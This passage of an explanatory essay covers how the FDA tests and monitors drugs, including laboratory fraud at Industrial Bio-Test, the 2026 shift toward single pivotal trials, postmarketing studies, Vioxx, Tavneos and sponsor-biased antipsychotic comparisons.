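Industrial Bio-Test Laboratories, near Chicago, was one of the country's largest testing contractors in the 1970s, and its clients included makers of drugs and pesticides. In 1976 Adrian Gross, an FDA scientist, noticed oddities in its rat study of the arthritis drug naproxen and visited the laboratory. Investigators found that staff had replaced dead animals with live ones without recording it and had reported results for tests that nobody had done. One animal room leaked so badly that employees called it "the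 Swamp". A jury convicted three former managers of fraud in 1983.

By then the FDA had issued its Good Laboratory Practice rules, which took effect in 1979. A laboratory must put one person in charge of each study, keep the raw data and tissue samples, and have a quality unit whose members do not work on the studies they check. An inspector can now ask to see the tissue slide that a number in a report is based on. The fraud had gone on for years while the companies paying for the tests accepted the reports, since they had little reason to question a result that showed no harm.

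The next step is the protocol, which fixes in advance whom the trial will enrol, what it will compare the drug with, and which outcome will decide success. A sponsor could cheat by picking a different outcome after seeing the results, but the FDA can catch this by comparing the final report with the dated protocol in its files. A weak comparison is harder to deal with because it breaks no rule. In *One Pivotal Trial, the New Default Option for FDA Approval*, Prasad and Makary (2026), two of the agency's leaders at the time, acknowledged that critics had faulted the FDA for letting companies test new drugs against treatments that Americans no longer used.

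In June 2026 the FDA proposed a pilot in which outside institutions would help sponsors develop and review protocols for first human trials, according to the Regulatory Affairs Professionals Society's *HHS and FDA propose clinical trial reforms to expedite drug development*. This could improve the protocols, but an institution that has helped write a protocol is not the ideal judge of it.

An ethics board, known in the United States as an institutional review board, must then approve the protocol and the consent form. A sponsor might play down the risks, and a commercial board that depends on sponsors' fees might not review them carefully. In 2009 congressional investigators sent three commercial boards a protocol for a fictitious surgical gel. Two rejected it, but the third, Coast IRB, approved it. In routine inspections, inspectors can check a board's minutes and files to see whether its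 members asked any questions.

Most large companies hire a contractor to find the clinics, train the staff and check the forms. The clinics usually get a fee for each patient, which tempts doctors to enrol people who don't qualify or to invent patients. The contractor's monitors visit the clinics and compare the forms with the medical charts, but they work for the sponsor, which may not welcome reports of problems.

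While a big trial is running, a data monitoring committee of outside experts looks at the results so far and can recommend stopping if the drug is doing harm. The committee for the 1989 heart-rhythm trial did this when patients on two of the drugs began dying in greater numbers. The company's staff should not see these interim results, because they could stop the trial when chance happens to favor the drug. If a sponsor looks at the data five times and stops at the first good result, a useless drug's chance of passing rises from 2.5% to about 7%. The committee's minutes and the stopping rule in the protocol would show whether someone had looked at the results improperly.

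When the trial ends, the company gives the FDA a file with a record for each patient, along with the full case forms for people who died or dropped out because of side effects. Siena and colleagues found that companies rarely share such patient-level data with outsiders, so the FDA sees far more than a journal's readers do. The company could still leave out or alter records, but the altered file would have to match thousands of charts in clinics it does not own.

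The agency's statisticians then redo the analysis. Suppose 100 patients take a drug and 100 take a placebo. Twenty of the drug patients quit, and 48 of the remaining 80 improve. Nobody quits the placebo, and 48 improve. The company can truthfully report that 60% of patients who completed treatment with the drug improved, compared with 48% on the placebo. If the statisticians count the patients who quit as failures, the result is 48% in each group and the benefit disappears. A summary might cover the choice of how to count those patients in one line, but anyone with the data can test its effect in an afternoon.

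Finally, inspectors visit some of the clinics and compare the company's file with the original charts. These visits can uncover fraud, but the FDA may not disclose what they find, as happened with a trial of the antibiotic Ketek. Aventis ran the trial on about 24,000 patients to answer the FDA's worries about side effects, including liver damage. Anne Kirkman-Campbell, a doctor in Gadsden, Alabama, enrolled more than 400 of them. The number looked suspicious, and inspectors found that she had made up data. She went to prison. But in January 2003 the FDA let its outside advisers vote on the drug without telling them about the fraud. It approved Ketek the following year, saying that it had not relied on the trial. Inspections are also rare. The health department's inspector general estimated in 2007 that the FDA had visited about 1% of trial sites over six years.

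This procedure makes it risky to invent results, because too many people hold a copy of some part of the record. It does much less to stop a sponsor from choosing a question likely to favor its drug and answering it honestly.

### The odds of passing by luck

Even an honest trial of a useless drug can succeed by chance. The usual standard lets a drug with no effect pass only 2.5% of the time, or 1 time in 40. If the company must pass two separate trials, the chance is 1/40 × 1/40, or 1 in 1,600.

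A sponsor can improve its odds by running more trials. If it runs five trials of a useless drug, and each has a 2.5% chance of success, the chance that all five fail is 0.975⁵, or 88.1%, so at least one succeeds 11.9% of the time. The chance of exactly one success is 5 × 0.025 × 0.975⁴, or 11.3%, which leaves about 0.6% for two or more.

| Trials of a useless drug | At least one success | At least two successes |
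|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5% | impossible |
| 2 | 4.9% | 0.06% |
| 5 | 11.9% | 0.6% |

A company that could run five trials and show only the successful ones would therefore get a useless drug past a rule requiring one successful trial about one time in eight, and past a rule requiring two about one time in 170. The FDA expects to see the failed trials too, including unpublished ones. FDA's *Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness for Human Drug and Biological Products* (2026), a draft guidance for companies, warns that a sound trial showing no effect could cast doubt on the successful ones.

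The value of a second trial depends on how many of the tested drugs work. Suppose companies test 1,000 drugs, 100 of them work, and a trial detects a working drug 90% of the time. With one trial each, 90 good drugs and about 22 useless ones pass, so about a fifth of the approved drugs do nothing. With two trials each, 81 good drugs pass and probably no useless ones, or at most one or two. The second trial keeps out about 22 useless drugs but also rejects, or at least delays, nine good ones.

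Now suppose that 500 of the 1,000 drugs work. One trial would let through 450 good drugs and about 12 useless ones. Requiring a second trial would block nearly all of those 12, but also 45 good drugs. For a disease with no treatment, losing the 45 good drugs might do more harm than approving the useless ones. The argument over whether to require one trial or two is largely about which of these cases is closer to the truth.

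Multiplying the odds also assumes that the two trials can go wrong only by chance and independently of each other. If both use the same poor comparison, they can give the same wrong answer. The FDA draft makes this point and suggests that two trials of different designs may be more convincing than an exact repeat.

### From two trials to one

Since 1997 the law has let the FDA approve a drug on one good trial plus "confirmatory evidence", such as animal studies or results from similar drugs. In February 2026 Marty Makary, then the FDA's commissioner, and Vinay Prasad, who ran its center for vaccines and other biological products, announced in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that one trial plus confirmatory evidence would become the default.

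Prasad and Makary argued that the two-trial rule made sense when companies tested substances with little idea of what they did in the body. Now, they wrote, companies often know how a drug should act and can observe whether it does. A single pivotal trial costs $30 million to $150 million and may take years. They added that two badly designed trials prove no more than one, and that reviewers can examine a trial more closely when they have only one to read. The FDA would still ask for a second trial when a drug's mechanism was vague, when the outcome was short-term or only a stand-in for better health, or when the first trial had a weakness.

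Their main example was imatinib, a leukemia drug that the FDA approved in 2001 based on blood counts and that later reduced deaths nationwide. One trial is clearly enough to identify a drug that effective, but the two-trial rule matters most for drugs with modest effects, where luck and trial design can produce the whole result. A second trial also brings in other doctors and clinics, so a fraud or a local quirk would have to happen twice to mislead the FDA. The promise to review a single trial more closely is a stronger argument, if the FDA has enough reviewers. *The FDA has over 1k open jobs* (Bilodeau, 2026) reports that the agency had more than 1,000 vacancies in November 2026, after a mass departure of staff the year before.

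Critics complained at least as much about how the change came about as about the change itself. In an interview for *Experts react to FDA's shift to single pivotal trials for most drugs* (Al-Faruque, 2026), Peter Pitts, a former FDA associate commissioner, asked whether anyone besides the two men had taken part in the decision. Robert Califf, a former commissioner, found the reasoning sensible but wanted far more detail, and pointed out that over half of approvals already rested on one trial. Richard Pazdur, who had long led the FDA's cancer work, cited the change and how the agency announced it as one of his reasons for leaving.

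Others thought the one-trial policy was hardly news. BioCentury's *FDA’s prosaic single-trial default standard* (2026) compared the two officials to the Molière character who is thrilled to learn that he has been speaking prose all his life. Investors wanted to know when the FDA would still require two trials, and BioSpace's *FDA’s One Trial Policy Not a Revolution but a Potentially Risky Evolution* quoted bank analysts who called this "a key unknown".

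The policy has outlasted both of the officials who wrote it. Makary resigned in May 2026, and Prasad had left his post by July. In June, under acting commissioner Kyle Diamantas, the FDA published the draft guidance. The law firm Latham & Watkins, in *FDA Revises Draft Guidance on Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness* (2026), reads the draft as formally making one trial the default. The FDA's 2019 draft had called two trials more convincing than one, and the new draft drops that comparison.

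But the new draft is stricter than the article. A company with a single trial will generally need either a "highly persuasive" result or strong confirmatory evidence. The FDA expects that evidence to come from other controlled trials, such as trials of the same drug in a closely related disease. A company that takes the second route therefore still relies on more than one controlled trial, though it may not have to run a new one. The agency also accepts that the 1-in-40 standard may be too weak for a single trial when there was little reason to expect the drug to work, but it gives no replacement figure. A single trial would have to meet a standard of 1 in 1,600 to match two ordinary trials, and Califf said that some of the large heart trials he had worked on essentially did.

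The draft is not binding, and King & Spalding's *FDA Signals Greater Flexibility for Single-Trial Drug Approvals* (2026) advised companies not to treat it as a shortcut. In July Diana DeGette, the senior Democrat on the House health subcommittee, complained in a statement to the U.S. House of Representatives (2026) that Makary's FDA had made major policy through journal articles and podcasts, so researchers could not tell what was official. That month Diamantas said some of those articles were not policy. The articles named in RAPS's *Diamantas backtracks on Makary's policies issued in journal articles* concern cell therapies and treatments for very rare genetic diseases, not the number of trials.

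Diamantas has since resigned too, and the White House has withdrawn its nominee for permanent commissioner. Sara Brenner is now taking over as acting chief, Gardner (2026) reports in *Sara Brenner again tapped to lead FDA as ‘acting’ commissioner*. On December 3, two days after that report, a Clinical Supply Leader columnist advised companies on planning for the one-trial standard in *The "Super-Pivotal" Trial And Clinical Supply*, so at least part of the industry expects the standard to last.

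With only one trial, there are also fewer patients in whom to spot side effects. If none of 1,500 people has a particular reaction, its true rate could still be as high as 1 in 500, at the usual 95% confidence level. The FDA can ask for a larger trial, or let the company sell the drug and study its safety afterwards.

### What recent approvals rested on

The number of trials behind each approval was falling long before 2026. *Changes in evidence used for FDA Novel Drug Approvals* (Narayan, Irvin and colleagues, *PLOS ONE*, August 2026) covers 6,763 registered studies of the new drugs that the FDA approved from 2016 to 2024. Of the drugs approved in 2016, 59% had three or more trials behind their approval. In 2024 only 6% did, and 69% had just one. Earlier research that the paper cites found that the share of approvals with two pivotal trials fell from about 81% in the mid-1990s to 53% in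 2015–2017.

Narayan and colleagues also report that the average number of trials per approval fell from 3.41 to 1.39. These averages are less reliable than the shares. They say that one drug with nine trials raised the 2023 average from 1.85 to 2.49. But the FDA approved 55 new drugs that year, so one such drug should have raised a simple average by only about 0.13. The calculation seems to count each drug once for every study registered on it.

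Industry's share of the studies rose from 45% for drugs approved in 2016 to 80% for those approved in 2024. The share sponsored by the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US government funder of medical research, fell from 3% to 0.3%. Industry's share did not rise steadily, and was only 42% for drugs approved in 2020. Part of the rise may come from how the shares were calculated. They cover all the studies registered on a drug, and university researchers often start studying a drug once it is on the market. Those researchers have had eight more years to study the drugs approved in 2016 than those approved in 2024.

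Industry sponsored most of the studies of drugs that the US Food and Drug Administration approved in 2022. A paper in *PLOS ONE* put industry's share at about 75%, including studies that companies sponsored jointly with others. An earlier paper, *Review of Evidence Supporting 2022 US Food and Drug Administration Drug Approvals*, put the share at 79% and found that the NIH was the sole sponsor of less than 1% of the studies.

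### Did the 1962 law keep good drugs from patients?

The economist Sam Peltzman argued in 1973 that the Kefauver-Harris Amendments had done more harm than good. Companies introduced around 40 new drugs a year in the decade before the law and about 16 a year after it. Peltzman estimated that without the law the number would have stayed near 40. He thought patients lost drugs that would have helped them and gained little in return, because doctors soon stopped prescribing useless products anyway.

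The number of new drugs did fall, but the decline began a few years before the law passed. Many of the missing drugs may have been no loss, since nearly a third of the products from 1938 to 1962 failed the later review. The failed products had stayed on the market for years, which is evidence against the idea that doctors quickly recognize a drug that doesn't work. A doctor whose eight patients all did well on a drug can't know how they would have done without it.

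Still, Peltzman was probably right that the law delayed or prevented some useful drugs. Later economists compared the United States with Britain, where the rules were looser, and found that research became less productive in both countries, but that the decline was larger in the United States. Patients who died waiting for a drug are harder to count than babies harmed by thalidomide, and regulators get far more blame for allowing a harmful drug than for delaying a useful one.

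### A regulator that lives on fees

In 1992, after years of complaints about slow reviews, Congress let the FDA charge drug companies. A company now pays more than $4 million to submit a full application, plus yearly fees. Industry money covers roughly two-thirds of what the agency spends on regulating drugs. In return, the FDA accepts deadlines, normally ten months for a standard review and six for an urgent one. The arrangement runs for five years at a time, and the agency negotiates the terms with the industry before Congress votes. The next renewal is due in 2027 (House Energy and Commerce Committee, *Chairmen Guthrie and Griffith Announce Hearing on Maintaining U.S. Leadership*, 2026).

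Critics say that the FDA now treats the companies as customers. The usual reply is that a company pays the application fee whether the FDA says yes or no, so a single approval earns the agency nothing extra. That is a good answer to the charge of bribery, but it doesn't address the FDA's review deadlines, which the industry helped to set. Daniel Carpenter and colleagues reported in 2008 that drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline were more likely to have serious safety problems later. FDA staff disputed this using the agency's own records. Outside influence on approvals is still hard to measure, according to RAPS's *Study highlights difficulty of measuring non-clinical factors* (August 2026).

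Without the fees, the FDA would depend on Congress for nearly all its money, and politicians have interests of their own. The government, not the industry, caused the agency's staff losses in 2025. It would make more sense to keep the fees and take the companies out of the negotiations over deadlines.

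## Watching a drug after sale: surveillance and the studies companies owe

Companies usually test a new drug on a few thousand people before the FDA approves it, often for less than a year. These tests can find common side effects that appear quickly, but rare or slow-developing harms tend to show up only after the drug is on sale, when the company already has the approval it sought.

### Why trials miss rare and slow harms

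Suppose a drug destroys the liver of 1 patient in 10,000. A trial of 3,000 patients would have only a 26% chance of including even one case (1 − 0.9999³⁰⁰⁰). For a 95% chance, it would need about 30,000 patients. If five million people later take the drug, about 500 will lose their livers.

A trial can also miss a harm that is already common among patients who don't take the drug. Suppose 1% of older patients have a heart attack in any given year, and a drug raises that to 1.5%. In a one-year trial with 1,500 patients on the drug and 1,500 on a placebo, there would be about 22 heart attacks in the drug group and 15 in the placebo group, and chance alone produces a gap that large about one time in five. Among five million users, the same drug would cause 25,000 extra heart attacks a year.

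Slow harms are even harder to detect, since a six-month trial can't find a disease that takes two years to develop. Companies also tend to leave very old or very sick people out of their trials, but doctors later prescribe the drug to such patients. Much larger and longer trials would delay good drugs too, so the FDA lets companies sell drugs with some questions unanswered and tries to answer them later.

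### Reports, owed studies and searches of records

The oldest method is the spontaneous report, in which a doctor, pharmacist or patient who suspects that a drug caused a harmful reaction tells the FDA or the manufacturer. The manufacturer must pass these reports on to the FDA, within 15 days if the reaction is serious and not on the label. FDA staff then look for reactions that are reported unusually often with one drug.

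Reporting suspected reactions works well for unusual conditions, such as the birth defects that led doctors to suspect thalidomide, but badly for common ones, because a doctor whose 70-year-old patient has a heart attack has little reason to blame a painkiller. Nobody knows how many reactions go unreported, and fifty reports could come from ten thousand users or ten million.

The FDA can also get the manufacturer to do a study. A postmarketing requirement is a study the company must do by law, and a postmarketing commitment is one it has agreed to do but that no statute or regulation requires. Wallach, Luxkaranayagam and colleagues (2019), in *Postmarketing commitments for novel drugs and biologics*, note that about 90% of postmarketing studies between 1990 and 2004 were commitments.

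Many commitments have little to do with patients. Wallach and colleagues counted 331 commitments for drugs the FDA approved from 2009 to 2012. Only 33 called for a new clinical trial, and most of the rest concerned matters such as manufacturing quality. The FDA's approval letters described the 33 trials in a median of 42 words, and only one description included the number of patients the company had to enrol. Such vague descriptions make it hard for outsiders to check whether a company has kept its commitment.

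The newest method is to search existing records, as the FDA's Sentinel system does with insurance claims and health records. FDA scientists write a computer program to answer a question, such as how many people had a stroke within a year of starting drug A, compared with drug B. Insurers and health systems run the program on their own files and send back summary results, so the patients' records stay where they are.

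Unlike spontaneous reports, Sentinel's records show how many people took each drug, and they include strokes that nobody suspected the drug of causing. But billing codes can be wrong, and doctors may give one drug to sicker patients than another. The manufacturer doesn't control the question, the data or the analysis, so Sentinel comes closer to independent research than a study the manufacturer is required to conduct.

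### Vioxx

Merck began selling the arthritis painkiller Vioxx in May 1999. Its selling point was that it hurt the stomach less than older painkillers. To prove this, Merck ran a trial called VIGOR, which gave 8,076 patients either Vioxx or the older drug naproxen for a median of nine months. Results in 2000 showed that Vioxx roughly halved serious stomach problems, but 20 patients on Vioxx had heart attacks, compared with 4 on naproxen.

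Merck explained the result by saying that naproxen protected the heart, as aspirin does. VIGOR had no placebo group, so it couldn't rule this out. But to explain the result, naproxen would have had to prevent 80% of heart attacks, and aspirin prevents perhaps a quarter to a third. The FDA's advisers discussed the problem in February 2001. The agency had no power to dictate a new label or demand a trial to settle the question. It had to negotiate with Merck, and the label didn't mention the VIGOR heart attacks until April 2002. Meanwhile Merck promoted Vioxx heavily, partly through ghostwritten papers.

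A Merck trial called APPROVe, designed to test whether Vioxx prevented growths in the colon, showed that the drug raised the risk of heart attacks, strokes and similar events. Merck gave 2,586 people either Vioxx or a placebo for up to three years. Forty-six people on Vioxx had such an event, compared with 26 on the placebo, which is about one extra event for every 140 people who took the drug for a year. Merck withdrew Vioxx on September 30, 2004, within days of hearing the results. By then more than 80 million people had taken it.

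Others could have found the danger earlier. Peter Jüni and colleagues later pooled the trials available at the end of 2000, which included 52 heart attacks among 20,742 patients, and found that Vioxx had more than doubled the risk of heart attack. Merck disputed their analysis. David Graham, an FDA scientist, searched the records of 1.4 million members of the Kaiser Permanente health plan and found that high doses of Vioxx roughly tripled the risk of serious heart disease compared with a rival drug. He estimated that Vioxx had caused 88,000 to 140,000 extra cases in the United States, but this figure is rough because he applied the risks from the trials to national prescriptions. Graham told the Senate that his superiors had pressed him to soften his conclusions.

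### What Congress changed in 2007

Vioxx was a major reason for the FDA Amendments Act of 2007. Starting in March 2008, the Act let the FDA require a company to run a study when the agency knew of or suspected a serious risk. The Act also set deadlines for talks with companies about safety label changes and let the agency order a change if the talks failed. It also required the FDA to build the surveillance system that became Sentinel.

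A December 2025 study in *JAMA Internal Medicine* tested whether the FDA had acted faster since then. According to AJMC's *Postmarket Drug Safety Timelines Largely Unchanged After FDA Amendments Act*, the researchers followed 560 drugs the FDA approved from 2001 to 2019. Of these, 23.2% later had at least one safety action, meaning a withdrawal, a new or stronger boxed warning, or a public safety notice, and 1.4% left the market for safety reasons.

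The time from approval to the first safety action fell by an estimated 60%, but the change was not statistically significant, as the confidence interval ran from an 85% fall to a 7% rise. This is weak evidence of a large improvement.

Among the 91 drugs that had an action in their first five years, the median time to that action fell from 3.1 years to 1.8, a statistically significant difference. The Act may have worked, or the FDA may have begun approving drugs on weaker evidence, so that problems surfaced sooner after sale. The study wasn't designed to separate these explanations.

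Action also came earlier for drugs that had a required safety study from the start. The studies may not be the reason, since the FDA presumably requires them where it already suspects a problem. The first action came much later for rare-disease drugs, probably because few people take them.

### Accelerated approval and the 2022 rules

Since 1992 the FDA has granted some drugs for serious diseases "accelerated approval" based on an indirect measure of benefit, such as tumor shrinkage. In return, the company must run a confirmatory trial to find out whether patients live longer or feel better. If the trial fails, the drug should be withdrawn, according to OPB's *Drugmakers are slow to prove medicines that got a fast track* (2023).

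A company whose drug is already selling has little to gain from a confirmatory trial and a lot to lose. An NPR analysis carried by Michigan Public (2022) found that 50 of the confirmatory studies then outstanding, or 42%, had started more than a year after approval or had not started at all. Four had not started after more than ten years. SADS's *How Much Do Physicians Really Know About FDA Drug and Device Regulation* (2024) cites government inspectors who found some trials running 5 to 12 years late.

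The bargain sometimes works as intended. SADS also notes that in the previous few years, companies had withdrawn about two dozen uses of drugs that had received accelerated approval, after the follow-up trials failed or stalled. Some drugs approved on such thin early evidence were bound to fail.

In December 2022 Congress let the FDA insist that a confirmatory trial be under way before it grants accelerated approval, and made it easier to withdraw that approval. Reshma Ramachandran of Yale, who had pushed for the change, wanted early starts to be the rule. In an NPR interview broadcast by KMUW (2023), she said the FDA's own research showed that early starts prevented long delays. Congress did not make them the rule. As an expert pointed out in KUNC's *The FDA recently gained more leverage over pharmaceutical companies* (2023), the law mostly allows the FDA to act but doesn't require it to.

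### Do companies finish the studies they owe?

Accounts published in 2026 give very different impressions of companies' progress on the studies they owe. *FDA finds most postmarketing requirements, commitments progressing on schedule* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports the FDA's figures for fiscal 2024. *Study* (Al-Faruque, 2026) describes a July paper in *JAMA Network Open* by Maximilian Siebert and colleagues, who found that companies had completed nearly nine in ten of the trials they examined. *The FDA requires follow-up studies for drugs and devices* (Hilzenrath, 2026), a KFF Health News analysis published in September, found hundreds of studies behind schedule.

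| Studies counted | Number | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements open in fiscal 2024 | 1,636 | 70% on schedule |
| Requirements set in fiscal 2018 | 316 | 35% fulfilled, 24% delayed |
| Commitments set in fiscal 2018 | 100 | 69% fulfilled |
| Trials in the *JAMA Network Open* sample | 88 | 86% complete |

The KFF analysis and the FDA's report hardly conflict, since most requirements can be on schedule while hundreds are late. If 70% of 1,636 open requirements are on schedule, then 489 are not, and another 79 open commitments are late. KFF also covered medical devices.

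The 70% figure includes many studies that have barely had time to fall behind. The FDA set 252 requirements in fiscal 2024, and 236 of them were still pending or under way. Without those, the share on schedule falls to about 65%. But studies drop off the list once they are finished, so late ones make up more of it, which makes the companies look worse.

Following the requirements from a single year is more informative. Of the 316 requirements the FDA set in fiscal 2018, companies had fulfilled 112 (35%) six years later and were late with 75. The other 129 were neither fulfilled nor delayed. Some of these studies have long deadlines, and the FDA may have released companies from others, so the 35% figure doesn't mean that companies had broken the other 65% of their obligations.

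The 86% figure comes from a surprisingly small sample. Siebert and colleagues started with 370 drugs that the FDA approved from 2016 to 2023, and found that companies owed 88 trials on 59 of them. Wallach and colleagues describe earlier research on 110 drugs from 2009 to 2012, which found that 97 had at least one requirement and that companies owed 110 new trials, an average of one per drug. At that rate, companies would have owed about 370 trials on the 370 drugs. Siebert's sample probably leaves out most of these, perhaps because they were hard to trace or not yet due. Trials that finish late also count as complete.

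Older research falls in between. *Many Drug Companies Fail to Conduct Timely Safety Checks on Medicines* (Emery, 2017) reports that companies never started 20% of the 614 studies the FDA ordered in 2009 and 2010, and that another 9% were delayed. A systematic review, *New Drug Postmarketing Requirements and Commitments in the US* (2022), found no evidence that companies completed either the required studies or the ones they had committed to more than two-thirds of the time. It also found that over half of the studies gave doctors new information or led the FDA to act, so the uncompleted ones probably matter.

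Companies don't always publish the studies they finish. Siebert and colleagues found published results for 94% of the efficacy trials but only 75% of the safety trials. The FDA also doesn't always know how a study is going. Companies owed it 750 annual progress reports in fiscal 2024, and it did not receive 101 of them that year.

### Tavneos

Tavneos treats a group of rare diseases in which the immune system attacks the blood vessels. The FDA approved it in October 2021 based on one trial, ADVOCATE, with 331 patients. The agency's review team had advised against approval, and its outside advisers were split. Because the safety data were limited, the FDA required the manufacturer, ChemoCentryx, to run another study that would look for liver damage, among other things. Amgen bought ChemoCentryx in 2022.

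The study was supposed to enrol 300 patients. As of the fall of 2025 it had 21, Hilzenrath reports. A study of 300 would have a 95% chance of including at least one case of a harm that affects 1 patient in 100. With 21 patients, the chance is 19%.

Warnings came from spontaneous reports and the medical literature instead. In a Federal Register notice (2026), the FDA listed 76 cases of liver injury up to October 2024 that Tavneos had possibly or probably caused. Fifty-four patients went to hospital and eight died. Seven had a condition that destroys the bile ducts and that nobody had expected when the FDA approved the drug. These cases establish a danger but not how common it is. The overdue study might have helped to show that.

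Recruiting patients with a rare disease is slow, and those who can get a drug on prescription have little reason to join a study of it. But Amgen was not losing money from the delay. Sales of Tavneos reached $459 million in 2025, up 62% from the year before, according to pharmaphorum's *Amgen baulks at FDA request to withdraw Tavneos*.

The FDA now wants Tavneos off the market for another reason, which is how ChemoCentryx handled the results of the ADVOCATE trial. When the company's staff first saw them in November 2019, the drug had failed to beat the standard treatment on the main measure (p = 0.1025). "We cannot afford to miss a superiority outcome here," the chief medical officer wrote. He and a colleague, who both knew which treatment each patient had received, chose nine patients to be reassessed for whether they had recovered. Before the reassessment, they had a statistician check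 that the changes they expected would make the result significant. An outside doctor who didn't know which treatment the patients had received then reclassified five Tavneos patients as successes, and p fell to 0.0132. The company sent the FDA only the second result.

In 2020, the agency's reviewers asked the company when it had unblinded the data, and got a misleading answer. They learned the truth in 2025 from an expert witness's report in a lawsuit by ChemoCentryx's shareholders. Amgen confirmed the main facts but argued that the changes had corrected real errors. In January 2026, it refused a request to withdraw the drug. BioSpace's *Amgen shores up Tavneos' FDA defense with Duke data analysis* reports that Amgen then asked Duke University researchers to reassess the patients. The FDA had already rejected this remedy in its notice, because analyzing the same data repeatedly makes a favorable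 result more likely to occur by chance.

In June the European regulator recommended revoking Tavneos's authorization (Barrie, 2026, *EMA backs market rollback of rare disease drug Tavneos over data concerns*). In the United States, Amgen may keep selling it until the FDA makes a final decision.

### An eye disease too rare for any one trial

The FDA did much better with GLP-1 drugs, the diabetes and weight-loss medicines that include Ozempic and Zepbound. In July 2024 researchers at one academic eye clinic reported that patients on semaglutide, the active ingredient in Ozempic, had a higher risk of NAION, a condition that can cause sudden, permanent loss of sight in one eye. They estimated about four times the usual risk for diabetics and nearly eight times for overweight patients.

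The FDA already held the companies' trial files, so it could investigate without waiting for the companies to do so. It pooled 126 trials with 134,253 patients, according to Pharmacy Times' *FDA Requires Class-Wide GLP-1 RA Labeling Changes for Potential NAION Risk* (2026). The trials had only 15 probable cases of NAION, 10 of them in patients on GLP-1 drugs. That is 6.4 cases per 100,000 patient-years on the drugs and 3.8 without them. If the drugs had no effect on the risk, a split at least this uneven would still occur by chance about one time in four.

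The agency then used Sentinel to compare diabetics who started a GLP-1 drug between 2019 and 2024 with those who started either of two other types of drug. The risk of NAION was 43% higher with GLP-1 drugs than with one type, a barely statistically significant difference, and 19% higher than with the other, which was not significant. The protocol, Sentinel Initiative's *Risk of NAION Following GLP-1 Receptor Agonist Use*, includes a procedure for checking whether the insurance codes identified real cases.

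On November 9, 2026, the FDA ordered the makers of all GLP-1 drugs to add a warning. The agency calls the risk "potential", which seems right, since the evidence is mixed and animal studies suggested no mechanism. Any real increase in risk is also far smaller than the clinic first estimated. A warning does patients little harm, so it makes sense to give one before the proof is complete. Even so, the FDA's order took 28 months. Britain's regulator, the MHRA, had already warned about semaglutide in February, in *Semaglutide (Wegovy, Ozempic and Rybelsus)* (2026).

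Surveillance can also clear a drug of a suspected risk. In January 2026 the FDA asked companies to remove a warning about suicidal thoughts from GLP-1 weight-loss drugs. One reason was a Sentinel study of 2,243,138 people that found no added risk of self-harm, according to The Medical Letter.

Sentinel suits drugs that millions of people take. It would be much less useful for Tavneos, because few people have the disease it treats. For rare diseases, the FDA still depends heavily on studies that manufacturers must run, and it has trouble getting them.

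### What happens to a company that is late

The 2007 law lets the FDA fine a company up to $250,000 for failing to carry out a required study, and up to $10 million in total if the failure continues. The maximum fine would equal only about eight days of Tavneos sales in 2025. The agency appears to have used these fines rarely, if ever. Undark's *Approve First, Ask Questions Later* describes a poor record of following up on required studies.

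The FDA can also try to take a drug off the market, but that hurts patients who benefit from it, so the threat is not very believable when the only offense is a late study. The agency's case against Tavneos is based on a lack of proof that the drug works and on false statements in the application, not on the overdue safety study. Merck paid far more over Vioxx than any FDA fine, including $4.85 billion in 2007 to settle patients' lawsuits, but that settlement came three years after the drug left the market.

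The FDA has the most power over a company just before it approves the company's drug. The 2022 rule uses that power for accelerated approvals, and Congress could extend it to safety studies like the one for Tavneos, which had ordinary approval. Some patients would wait longer for new drugs, but companies would probably enrol patients faster if they had to enrol the first hundred before selling the drug.

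## Comparing treatments: trials that no manufacturer would pay for

The FDA can make a company study its own drug, but the approval rules don't require the company to show that the drug is better than the treatments doctors already use. Somebody with high blood pressure has to choose among dozens of pills, and knowing that all of them beat a placebo doesn't help much.

Suppose a company sells a new blood pressure pill for $500 a year and an old generic costs $25. If the company pays for a trial against the generic and its pill works better, it may sell somewhat more of a pill that already sells well. If the trial finds no difference, it could lose most of its customers. Unless the company is very sure its pill will prove better, it is better off not running the trial. The generic's makers won't pay for the trial either. Several of them sell the same drug at a thin margin, so whichever one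 paid would share the benefit with all the others.

A company has even less reason to check whether a popular use of its drug is harmful. Once the FDA has approved a drug for one purpose, doctors may legally prescribe it for others. If they already do so widely, a trial can add little to sales and could end them.

### How each company's drug wins its own trials

Companies do pay for comparisons with a rival's drug when they expect their own to do better. In the 1990s several firms began selling new schizophrenia drugs, known as second-generation antipsychotics, and ran trials against one another's products. In *Why Olanzapine Beats Risperidone, Risperidone Beats Quetiapine, and Quetiapine Beats Olanzapine*, Heres, Davis and colleagues (2006) took the abstracts of 30 company-funded trials, replaced the drug names with "Drug A" and "Drug B", and hid the doses. Two doctors who didn't know who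 had paid for the trials then judged which drug each abstract favored. They chose the sponsor's drug in 27 of the 30.

If each side had an even chance, a result that lopsided would occur about once in 237,000 tries. The doctors' scale had no score for a tie, so some of the 27 wins were narrow. But one drug being better can't explain why trials of the same two drugs reached opposite conclusions depending on which manufacturer had paid.

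Heres and colleagues also read the full reports for design choices that could have tilted the results, an obvious one being the dose of the rival's drug. By the mid-1990s, studies had put the best dose of risperidone at 4 to 8 mg a day and found that higher doses caused more side effects without adding benefit. Competitors' trials sometimes allowed up to 12 mg, while risperidone's maker used 2 to 6 mg. Trials involving olanzapine often capped the dose at 15 mg, though 20 mg was the most effective. A trial can make a rival's drug look hard to tolerate by giving too much of it, or weak by giving too little, even if every number in the report is true.

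Short trials can favour drugs that reach an effective dose quickly. Doctors can start olanzapine at full strength but have to raise the dose of some other antipsychotics slowly, so patients on those drugs may spend much of a trial lasting a few weeks below an effective dose. A sponsor can also enrol patients whom the rival drug has already failed to help. Risperidone had been on the market for more than five years when several newer drugs were compared with it, and researchers seldom reported whether they had excluded people it hadn't helped.

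A sponsor that doubts its drug can beat a rival may try to show only that it is "non-inferior", meaning not worse by more than a set margin. Some trials require the drug to keep just over 60% of the rival's effect. If the rival lowered a symptom score by 20 points, the sponsor's drug would pass as long as the trial ruled out an effect below about 12 points, though most patients would not consider a 12-point drug equal to a 20-point one.

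Heres and colleagues called their explanations speculative, since only rerunning a trial with a fairer dose could prove that the dose had affected the result. They also found that companies often ran their trials better than independent researchers did, and that some independent trials had as few as nine patients in a group. They suggested, among other things, that a sponsor ask the competitor to recommend a dose for its own drug, which would cost almost nothing.

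Company trials can still be useful when combined. *A Meta-Analysis of Head-to-Head Comparisons of Second-Generation Antipsychotics* pooled 78 studies with 13,558 participants and ranked olanzapine ahead of risperidone and risperidone ahead of quetiapine. A doctor who read only one company's trials could not have worked out this ranking.

### Testing treatments that doctors already trusted

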